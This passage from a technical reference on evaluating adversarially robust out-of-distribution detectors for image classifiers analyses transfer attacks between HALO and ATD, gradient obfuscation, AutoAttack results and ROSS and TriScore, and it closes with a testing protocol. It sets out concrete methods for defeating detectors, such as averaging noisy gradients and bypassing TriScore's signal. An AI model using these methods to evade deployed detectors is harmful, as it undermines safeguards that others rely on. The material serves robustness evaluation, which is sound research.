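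### How large the asymmetry is

Lyons Keenan and colleagues print the gap beside each transferred AUROC, and on CIFAR-100 the gaps make HALO look much more resistant. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its gap exceeds ATD's by 11.5 points. A gap is the loss to the detector's own attack minus the loss to the transferred one, so the difference has two parts:

$$\underbrace{(43.1-33.6)}_{\text{own attacks}} + \underbrace{(11.9-10.0)}_{\text{transferred attacks}} \approx 11.5.$$

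HALO lost 9.6 more points to its own attack than ATD lost to its own, and 1.9 fewer to the transferred attack. More than four-fifths of HALO's apparent advantage therefore comes from doing worse under its own attack, which is little evidence of resistance. ATD had less to lose because its clean AUROC was only 7 points above guessing. With SVHN as the OOD set, the two differences are closer, at 5.6 and 6.2 points.

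The transfer share corrects for the difference in damage from the detectors' own attacks, and the asymmetry remains, at 23% against 35% and 18% against 34%. But a share calculated from AUROC points is still distorted. When a detector separates the ID and OOD sets almost perfectly, an attack can shift the scores a long way before many ID–OOD pairs change order. The same shift lowers AUROC by far more points when the scores already overlap.

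A common statistical model removes most of this effect. Suppose the ID and OOD scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, perhaps after a rescaling that preserves their order. If the two averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = 100\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. HALO's clean AUROC of 95.03 on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, corresponds to a distance of 2.33. ATD's attack reduces the distance to 1.38, and HALO's own attack reduces it to 0.27. The transferred attack thus removed 0.95 of the 2.06 that the direct attack removed, or 46%.

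Applied to every pairing, again as this reference's own calculation, the model gives these shares under "both":

| ID set | OOD set | HALO, share in AUROC points | HALO, share in distance | ATD, share in AUROC points | ATD, share in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 41% | 48% | 40% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 31% | 46% | 34% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 23% | 23% | 35% | 33% |
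| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 18% | 22% | 34% | 38% |

Real scores won't follow normal distributions exactly, so the decimal places in these shares mean little, but the pattern is clear. On CIFAR-10, all four shares are between 46% and 48%. On CIFAR-100, they fall in both directions, but much further for attacks on HALO. Unequal starting points therefore don't fully explain the asymmetry.

### A resistant HALO or a poor source

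HALO's own attack can test whether HALO is more resistant on CIFAR-100. Measured by distance, that attack did 3% less damage on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 when the other CIFAR dataset was the OOD set, and 6% less when SVHN was. ATD's attack did less than half as much damage on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. An attacker with full access could therefore fool HALO about as easily on both datasets, but ATD's images were less effective against it on CIFAR-100.

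This makes ATD's quality as a source of attacks the more likely explanation, though two detectors aren't enough to confirm it. HALO could have become resistant to the kinds of change that ATD's attack makes while staying vulnerable to others.

One reason to suspect ATD is that it hardly works as a detector in one of these pairings. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its clean AUROC is 56.97. Azizmalayeri and colleagues got 57.5 for the same pairing, so the low score isn't due to bad training by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. A detector that can barely tell the two sets apart may be a poor guide to the changes that would make another detector confuse them.

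ATD's low AUROC can't fully explain the asymmetry, which is at least as large with SVHN, where ATD's clean AUROC is a respectable 78.22. ATD's images also worked well on ATD itself in both pairings. Zhang and colleagues found that the success of transfer between classifiers correlated much more strongly with the source's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's than with the source's accuracy. By analogy, ATD's low AUROC matters less than whether its gradients resemble HALO's, which nobody has measured.

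### The missing extra data

ATD had the extra training images only on CIFAR-10. This is a serious complication because the move to CIFAR-100 changed ATD's training as well as the dataset. The extra-data version also used a slightly different network and trained for longer. The two detectors' clean AUROCs were within 3 points of each other on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 11 points apart on CIFAR-100.

The asymmetry appears exactly where ATD lost the advantage of more training data. Perhaps more data had made ATD's gradients depend more on the images and less on the peculiarities of one training set. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transfer worse from source models whose loss varies with the training data, and a detector trained on 500 images per class seems likely to have that problem. But HALO also had only 500 images per class, and its attacks on ATD remained more effective.

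Extra data could also have had the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that a source trained on the original data distribution generally aligns better with targets than one trained on a different distribution. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, so their distribution was probably close to CIFAR-10's.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues had already trained an ATD on CIFAR-10 without extra data for their main benchmark, so they could fairly easily have investigated the asymmetry by exchanging attacks between that model and HALO. If HALO's transfer share had dropped well below ATD's, the asymmetry would be due to how ATD was trained rather than to something specific to CIFAR-100.

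### What HALO and ATD have in common

ATD's discriminator works on features from a network trained with HAT, and HALO borrows part of the same method. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training moves a classifier's decision boundary unnecessarily far from the training images in some directions, which lowers accuracy. HAT counters this with "helper" examples. It doubles an adversarial change $\delta$ and trains the network to give $x+2\delta$ the label $\tilde y$ that an ordinary network gives to $x+\delta$. Its loss for each ID image is

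$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_\delta \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+2\delta),\tilde y\big).$$

Here $f$ stands for the softmax output, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. HALO uses this same loss on ID images and adds the following for each outlier $x'$, with weight $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),\mathcal U\big)+\beta\max_\delta \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),f(x'+\delta)\big).$$

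HALO is thus close to HAT with outliers, so it should be a good source of attacks on ATD. In the earlier test of ATD, HAT was the best of seven sources, with a share of 31% under "both". HALO's 34% to 40% on CIFAR-10 looks similar, although the earlier test used FGSM and different OOD sets.

This similarity might even help attacks transfer better from HALO to ATD than from ATD to HALO. To flatten or sharpen HALO's output, an attack has to move features that ATD's network probably has too, and ATD's discriminator may respond to almost any large movement. An attack on ATD only has to move the features in the direction that the discriminator uses, which may have little effect on HALO's class probabilities. But the same argument applies to CIFAR-10, where attacks transferred equally well in both directions.

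Similarity in training also does not explain why attacks transferred better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. HALO and the feature network of ATD had more in common on CIFAR-100, where they had the same architecture, number of passes and ID training images, though only HALO also trained on outliers.

More generally, two adversarially trained networks should have much in common. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares which changes to an image leave different networks' features unchanged. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks largely agreed, even when their architectures differed. This agreement doesn't show that the networks are vulnerable to the same attacks, but Awad and colleagues found that attacks transferred strongly between such networks on ImageNet. Adversarially trained convolutional classifiers kept an average accuracy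 of only 9.02% under attacks generated on other classifiers of that kind.

The attack may partly explain the weaker transfer between HALO and ATD. Awad and colleagues allowed twice the budget, 16/255, and used MIG. This method averages gradients over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black up to full brightness, rather than taking the gradient at the image alone. It also carries momentum from one step to the next. They report that MIG transfers between convolutional networks and transformers in a way that PGD does not. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used plain PGD, so a better transfer attack might well have raised the shares in both directions.

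The detectors' different tasks could also limit transfer. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) tests ROBIN, a model built from simple classifiers, against attacks transferred from an ordinary multiclass network trained on the same dataset. These attacks left ROBIN with much higher accuracy than a direct attack did, even though the models had been trained against perturbations of 8/255. HALO and ATD's discriminator are mismatched in a similar way, since HALO sorts images into classes and the discriminator only separates ID from OOD. This mismatch helps explain why the shares are moderate, but not why one direction would be worse.

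### The losses behind the attacks

The mismatch between the loss in HALO's attack and its MSP score may grow with the number of classes. For an OOD→ID attack on a network with $K$ classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$p_k-\frac1K.$$

PGD pushes up the logit of every class whose probability is above average and pushes down the others. If the runner-up class has a probability of 5% and there are ten classes, the average is 10%, so PGD pushes the runner-up's logit down, which helps raise the largest probability. With a hundred classes, the average is only 1%, so PGD pushes that logit up, which works against raising the largest probability.

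HALO's own attack may therefore be a little weaker on CIFAR-100 than an attack on MSP would be. A stronger attack would increase HALO's loss to its own attack and lower its transfer share further, so this weakness can't have caused the asymmetry in shares. It could have affected the images that HALO supplied to ATD, but whether it made them better or worse is unknown.

ATD's attack directly raises or lowers the discriminator's output, so its loss matches ATD's score. This makes it the right attack for ATD, but it may be too specialized to work well on other detectors. A tester could craft a second set of images by attacking the class probabilities of ATD's feature network, then test HALO on them. If those images transferred much better, that would suggest the discriminator is the reason ATD is a poor source.

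### How much could be chance

The exchange has one result per detector and pairing, with no repeat training runs. Elsewhere, the team reports standard deviations for HALO of 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 under "both". These are for averages over several OOD sets, and scores on a single set can vary more. The team reports no standard deviations for ATD.

HALO's AUROCs in the exchange also differ from those in the main benchmark, which used GEN instead of MSP as the detection score. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set for CIFAR-10, HALO had 83.44 on clean images and 48.85 under "both" in the benchmark, compared with 85.71 and 45.48 in the exchange. The choice of score probably isn't the only reason. When the team compared the two scores over six OOD sets, MSP averaged 1.3 points lower than GEN on clean images, but in the exchange HALO's clean AUROC is higher than in the benchmark. The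 exchange may have used a separately trained HALO, in which case it didn't test the exact model behind the benchmark results.

ATD's results on CIFAR-100 also changed, although its score function stayed the same. With SVHN as the OOD set, its result on clean images rose from 75.71 in the main comparison to 78.22 in the exchange, and its result under "both" rose from 31.38 to 34.86.

The losses to each detector's own attack also changed between the main comparison and the exchange. On CIFAR-100, they changed by about one point for both detectors and both OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, HALO's changed by about five points. If losses to transferred attacks vary by similar amounts, the 1.9-point difference between HALO and ATD with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set could easily be chance. The 6.2-point difference with SVHN is less likely to be chance, but it is one result from one pair of models.

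Testing HALO and ATD with attacks generated against a third detector would be more informative than another exchange between the two. The team's only other black-box test of HALO, Square Attack, covered only CIFAR-10 and didn't include ATD. TRADES would be a good source of attacks because it is related to both detectors, through HALO's loss and HAT's, which both extend it, and because the team had already trained a TRADES model on CIFAR-100. Each detector's performance drop under the TRADES attacks could be divided by its drop under attacks generated against itself. If the resulting ratios were similar for HALO and ATD, that would suggest that ATD is a poor source of attacks. If HALO's ratio were again much smaller, the case that HALO is more resistant would be considerably stronger.

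## What a passed transfer test leaves open, and which checks help

A network can pass a transfer test and still have almost no robustness. In *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to keep the features of each class close together and far from those of other classes, and combined this with adversarial training. To check for obfuscated gradients, they crafted PGD images on several networks with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. The table shows their network's accuracy on these images for CIFAR-10, where its accuracy on clean images was 91.89%.

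| Source of the PGD images | Accuracy of the defended network (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-19 | 88.80 |
| Adversarially trained VGG-19 | 72.53 |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 71.72 |
| The defended network itself | 49.10 |

The direct attack did by far the most damage. Iterative attacks also beat one-step attacks, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. Mustafa and colleagues concluded that their defence didn't obfuscate its gradients.

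A year later, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the defence with a budget of 8/255, and accuracy fell to 0.28%. They may have tested a different trained version. They list the previously reported accuracy as 32.32%, which isn't in the 2019 paper's tables, and their copy of the network scored 89.16% on clean images. Almost none of the reported robustness was real, whichever earlier figure is used.

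Most of the error seems to have come from a weak direct attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual loss for attacking classifiers, reduced accuracy to 8.16% in 100 steps, so the gradients were usable. Mustafa and colleagues had taken only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget $\varepsilon$. Those steps can move a pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, but the range allowed for each pixel is $2\varepsilon$ wide. Because their PGD started from a random point, a pixel that started on the wrong side of its original value could not reach the edge of the range that was best for the attack.

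An adaptive attack aimed at the loss used in training lowered accuracy only from 46.7% to 44.75%, but choosing a better loss does little to strengthen an attack if the attack can't optimise it.

### A counterexample to the checklist

Gradients can be obfuscated even when all five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues are absent. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to papers that treat the list as a sufficient test. Their counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds random noise to a network's weights or features each time the network runs, and learns during adversarial training how much to add. In its designers' tests, PNI showed none of the five signs.

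Popovic and colleagues attacked PNI with ordinary PGD and with a version that averages 25 noisy gradients before each step. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EoT). These are their results for a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 4/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | PGD with EoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12 | 50.94 | – |
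| Noise in the weights | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| Noise in the features | 82.08 | 55.12 | 42.64 |

The noise in the weights seems to add almost 10 points of robustness under ordinary PGD, but with averaged gradients, the noisy network is 6 points less robust than the one without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy networks that Popovic and colleagues trained, including six transformers.

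Averaging matters so much because it makes the sign of a noisy gradient more reliable. Suppose that at some pixel the true gradient is a fifth as large as the standard deviation of the noise. A single noisy gradient then has the right sign 58% of the time, so right and wrong moves mostly cancel and the pixel moves only 16% as far in the right direction as it could. Averaging 25 gradients cuts the noise to a fifth, so the sign is right 84% of the time and the pixel moves 68% as far as it could.

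Ordinary PGD still works to some extent against PNI, because each step draws fresh noise and some of the errors cancel. PNI therefore weakens the attack without producing the five signs, which appear when an attack has almost stopped working. Several steps are still more effective than one, and a larger budget still does more damage. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EoT attack to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

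### Why a weak source makes the test easy to pass

If the source model is poor, almost any direct attack will pass a transfer test. Images made on the ordinary VGG-19 lowered the accuracy of Mustafa and colleagues' network by 3 points, so a direct attack that lowered it by 4 points would have passed. With images made on Mądry and colleagues' network, a direct attack had to lower accuracy by just over 20 points to pass. Both tests were far too easy, because the network could lose nearly all its accuracy under attack.

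Using several sources would not have been enough here. Suppose that the three sources had fooled the network on entirely different pictures, and that pictures it misclassified when clean stayed misclassified. The combined accuracy would have been

$$91.89 - 3.09 - 19.36 - 20.17 = 49.27,$$

which is still slightly above the 49.10 from the direct attack. No combination of these images could have raised the alarm in a comparison of overall accuracy.

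Stronger transfer attacks try to find changes that work beyond the source. One common method, the momentum iterative method (MIM), keeps a running total of past gradients:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}.$$

Each step follows the sign of $m_{t+1}$, and a larger $\mu$ makes old gradients fade more slowly. Directions that recur across steps add up, while those that matter at only one point tend to cancel. The recurring directions are more likely to exploit a weakness that the target also has.

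A better attack can't make up for a badly matched source model. Mustafa and colleagues used the ordinary VGG-19 as the source for five attacks, including FGSM, PGD and MIM, and their defended network kept between 88.2% and 88.8% accuracy against all of them. Changing the source to an adversarially trained network lowered accuracy by a further 16 points. The choice of attack mattered more when they trained the defence without attacked images. That version kept 85.5% accuracy under transferred FGSM and 76.4% under transferred PGD.

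For an adversarially trained detector, the first source to try is therefore another adversarially trained detector, preferably one with the same network design. More sources are still worth adding, as the experiment with 60 deepfake detectors showed.

### Changing the loss and dropping the gradient

AutoAttack combines four attacks because each can fail badly on some networks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The table shows accuracy under each attack for four defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, including the 2020 defences by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The budget was 8/255, except in the last row, where it was 0.031.

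| Defence | Reported earlier (%) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy (%) | Auto-PGD, DLR (%) | FAB (%) | Square (%) | Worst per image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

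The three gradient attacks agree to within half a point on the network of Mądry and colleagues but disagree widely on the other networks, which is a useful warning.

The defence of Pang and colleagues keeps 89.48% under one loss and nothing under another. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient when a network is extremely confident. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) avoids this by dividing one gap between logits by another. For a correctly classified image with its logits in descending order, $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge z_3 \ge \dots$, it is

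$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

If the first class is correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −0.5 both for logits of 10, 5 and 0 and for logits of 100, 50 and 0. In the second case, the softmax probability of the first class rounds to exactly 1, so cross-entropy gives PGD no usable gradient.

FAB and the DLR loss are designed to change a classifier's predicted label, so they must be adapted before they can test a detector. One adaptation is to attack the detector's logit as well as the probability computed from it.

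Square Attack was the strongest single attack on the defence of Xiao and colleagues, where gradient attacks were misleading. On the defence of Mustafa and colleagues, it left 33.91% robust accuracy. That result would have shown that the 49.10% in their transfer table was too high, but it would have appeared to confirm the 32.32% figure, even though the true value was near zero. A gradient-free search can reveal that gradient attacks have overestimated robustness, but its failure to find adversarial inputs is weak evidence of robustness, because random search in thousands of dimensions is slow.

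Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran Square Attack on HALO for 1,000 iterations, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, HALO's AUROC in the "both" setting was 68.56 under Square Attack, 45.48 under HALO's own PGD attack and 69.15 on the images transferred from ATD. With SVHN as the OOD set, the figures were 80.80, 57.52 and 83.52, in the same order.

So the results of two very different attacks suggest that HALO's own PGD attack isn't badly broken. But Square Attack looks underpowered here. It lowered AUROC by 43% as many points as PGD did, whereas on the classifier of Mądry and colleagues it lowered accuracy by 79% as many points as the full AutoAttack. Accuracy and AUROC aren't strictly comparable, but Croce and Hein allowed 5,000 queries, and the version for HALO accepted changes based on the entropy of the output even though the detector's score was MSP. A longer search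 using MSP would be a better test.

### Steps, budgets and restarts

The small drop in HALO's average AUROC under "both" with more PGD steps had almost stopped by 40 steps:

| Steps | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 63.06 | 62.23 | 61.94 | 61.81 | 61.76 | 61.75 |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues set each step to $2.5\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so every attack in the table could move a pixel by at most 20/255 in total, counting all its steps. The results show that 40 steps are fine enough, but not what a longer path would do. A pixel may need to cross its allowed range more than once if its best direction changes as the other pixels move. Repeating the test with a fixed step size would check this, because adding steps would then lengthen the path.

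Very large steps are also worth trying. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD at three step sizes, the largest of which was $2\varepsilon$, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Auto-PGD usually did better. In most of the cases where it did worse, PGD with the largest step size worked best, which Croce and Hein attribute to gradient masking. If large steps work better than small ones against a detector, the gradient near the image is probably a poor guide for the attack.

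Increasing the budget mainly checks the attack, which must bring a detector's AUROC to 50 or below once the changes are unlimited. Passing this check is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack can work well at large budgets and still miss most of the harmful changes at 8/255. This is how the network of Mustafa and colleagues passed.

Restarts may help more if each has a different target. Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of an attack that accepts any wrong label with nine runs that each aimed at a particular label. The targeted runs lowered accuracy further on 35 of 36 networks trained on CIFAR or ImageNet, by as much as 12 points. There were nearly twice as many targeted runs, but adding random restarts seldom makes that much difference.

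The same trick can be used against detectors that score images by softmax confidence. In an OOD→ID attack, the attacker can try raising the confidence in each class in turn and keep the best result. This should help most when the original image has no obvious class to push toward. Meinke and colleagues suggested this difficulty as an explanation when their attacks on GOOD fell short.

### ROSS and an attack on the score underneath

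ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no retraining. It takes an existing score, such as GEN, and evaluates it on 25 copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise. In this method a high score means in-distribution. Let $m$ be the median of the 25 scores and $d$ their median absolute deviation, a measure of how much they vary. The final score is

$$S = \min(\tau_5, m) + \max(0,\, m - \tau_5)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right),$$

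where $\tau_5$ is the level that 95% of ID validation images exceed and $\lambda$ is 0.05. An image gets a bonus for a stable score, but only if its median is already high enough to look in-distribution.

Stoica and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD in each direction. The table gives AUROCs at 8/255, averaged over the OOD sets of OpenOOD. The second base score, fDBD, estimates how far an image is from the classifier's decision boundaries.

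| Detector | CIFAR-10, ID→OOD | CIFAR-10, OOD→ID | CIFAR-100, ID→OOD | CIFAR-100, OOD→ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 26.04 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 5.87 |
| ROSS with GEN | 56.85 | 54.32 | 43.73 | 43.94 |
| fDBD | 35.54 | 17.86 | 11.03 | 11.02 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 59.10 | 58.81 | 42.59 | 44.72 |

The comparison is unequal because PGD followed the gradient of the base score in every row. This attacks GEN directly but is in effect a transferred attack on ROSS, though from a very closely matched source, since both detectors use the same network. The rise from 3.51 to 54.32 therefore combines any real gain in robustness with the effect of attacking the wrong function.

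The base attack could miss a large increase in the score because it follows the gradient of the base score, which ignores the deviation $d$. Suppose $\tau_5$ is 2 and an OOD image has a median of 3 and a deviation of 0.1. Its score is $2 + 1 \times 1.5 = 3.5$. If an attacker leaves the median alone and reduces the deviation to 0.02, the score becomes $2 + 1 \times 3.5 = 5.5$.

Stoica and colleagues tried an adaptive EoT attack on ROSS itself, using CIFAR-10, a budget of 4/255 and $N=5$ samples. It left the AUROC about 3 points higher than the attack on the base score did. They argue that this is expected because the base score gives a precise direction while EoT relies on noisy estimates, and they cite earlier work where EoT helped only when the noise was much stronger.

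Their explanation may well be right, but the result isn't reassuring, because ROSS did worse under a transferred attack than under its own adaptive attack, a negative transfer gap of about 3 points. ROSS's scores are random, so part of the difference could be chance. When Stoica and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies from 5 to 100, the AUROC under one attack at this budget moved by up to 1.7 points. If the rest of the gap is real, the adaptive attack missed harmful changes that a simpler attack had found, so its failure isn't evidence that ROSS is robust.

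The median may be part of the problem, because the median of five scores is the score of one copy, and its gradient comes from that copy alone. An attacker could replace the median with the mean when computing gradients, average over a hundred copies instead of five, and start from the images that the base attack found. The attack could then add a term for $d$. PNI lost 16 points when Popovic and colleagues averaged its gradients properly, though PNI adds noise inside the network, whereas ROSS adds it to the image.

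Stoica and colleagues also report that black-box attacks couldn't reliably degrade ROSS within 8/255, but they don't give AUROCs. They didn't attack both sets at once. The figures in the table are still valid upper bounds, though they are probably loose.

### TriScore and attacks that ignore the detector

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from one fixed classifier: an energy score, a measure of how close the image is to a change of label, and a measure of how much flipping or slightly cropping the image changes the prediction. It gives more weight to whichever signals are unusually high for that image.

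TriScore was tested on ImageNet with ten attacks, mostly at 4/255. It had the highest average AUROC of 16 methods on all four networks, between 62.11 and 72.04, and beat the runner-up by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The attacks included AutoAttack, Square Attack and a version of BPDA, a technique for getting past steps that have no useful gradient, but they all targeted the classifier's label and none took the detector into account. The detectors were also supposed to flag the altered ImageNet pictures, which the CIFAR benchmarks would count as a mistake.

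Gursoy and Mansard describe the attacks as non-adaptive and report that TriScore doesn't withstand an attacker who targets it. Images crafted against TriScore often also evaded five simpler detectors, including MSP, GEN and the energy score.

The second signal looks awkward to attack. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four, and let $v$ be the gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to the network's late features. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the signal is

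$$B = -\log\frac{\Delta^2}{\|v\|^2} = \log\|v\|^2 - 2\log\Delta.$$

To follow the gradient of $B$, an attacker has to differentiate $v$, which is already a gradient. The attacker can avoid this by treating $\|v\|$ as a constant and attacking only $\Delta$. This barely weakens the attack on a convolutional network whose late features feed a linear final layer, because $v$ is a fixed combination of that layer's weights until the order of the top five classes changes. The attacker then only has to push the image further into the wrong class, which increases $\Delta$ and decreases $B$.

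For future work, Gursoy and Mansard suggest making the weighting of the signals random or non-differentiable, so that it doesn't "expose a clean gradient path". This would obfuscate the gradients. It might stop the attack they used, but Athalye and colleagues broke defences that relied on the same idea.

### A short protocol

The order below puts the cheap checks first, because they repair the direct attack before the tester compares it with anything else.

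| Check | If it does more damage, or fails as described | If it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run PGD on the detector's score in all three directions, then remove the limit on the budget | An unlimited AUROC above 50 means the attack is broken, and no robustness figure is justified yet | The attack works at large budgets; its AUROC at 8/255 is an upper bound |
| 2. Vary the number and size of steps, the form of the score and the goal of each restart | The earlier figure was too high; continue until the AUROC levels off | More of the same kind of attack doesn't help |
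| 3. If anything in the detector is random, average gradients over more and more samples | Noise was hiding part of the weakness | The noise probably isn't what limits this attack |
| 4. Run a gradient-free search on the score, with at least 5,000 queries | The gradients or the loss misled PGD | PGD isn't worse than a slow search |
| 5. Transfer images from several sources, including a close relative, and compare them with random noise | The direct attack missed harmful changes; restart it from these images | The direct attack beats these sources, which means little if they barely beat noise |
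| 6. Write an attack for this detector, replacing any step that blocks or distorts the gradient | The general attacks overestimated its robustness | The detector has survived one informed attempt |

Whenever a later check succeeds, the tester should return to the second step, using the new images as starting points. At the end, the tester should report the AUROC computed on the most harmful version of each image across all the attacks.

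If that figure is 45, the tester can say that the robust AUROC is at most 45 and list the attacks that failed to lower it further. Whether the robust AUROC is close to 45 is a judgement about how good those attacks were. Only a certified bound can show that it is not below 45.
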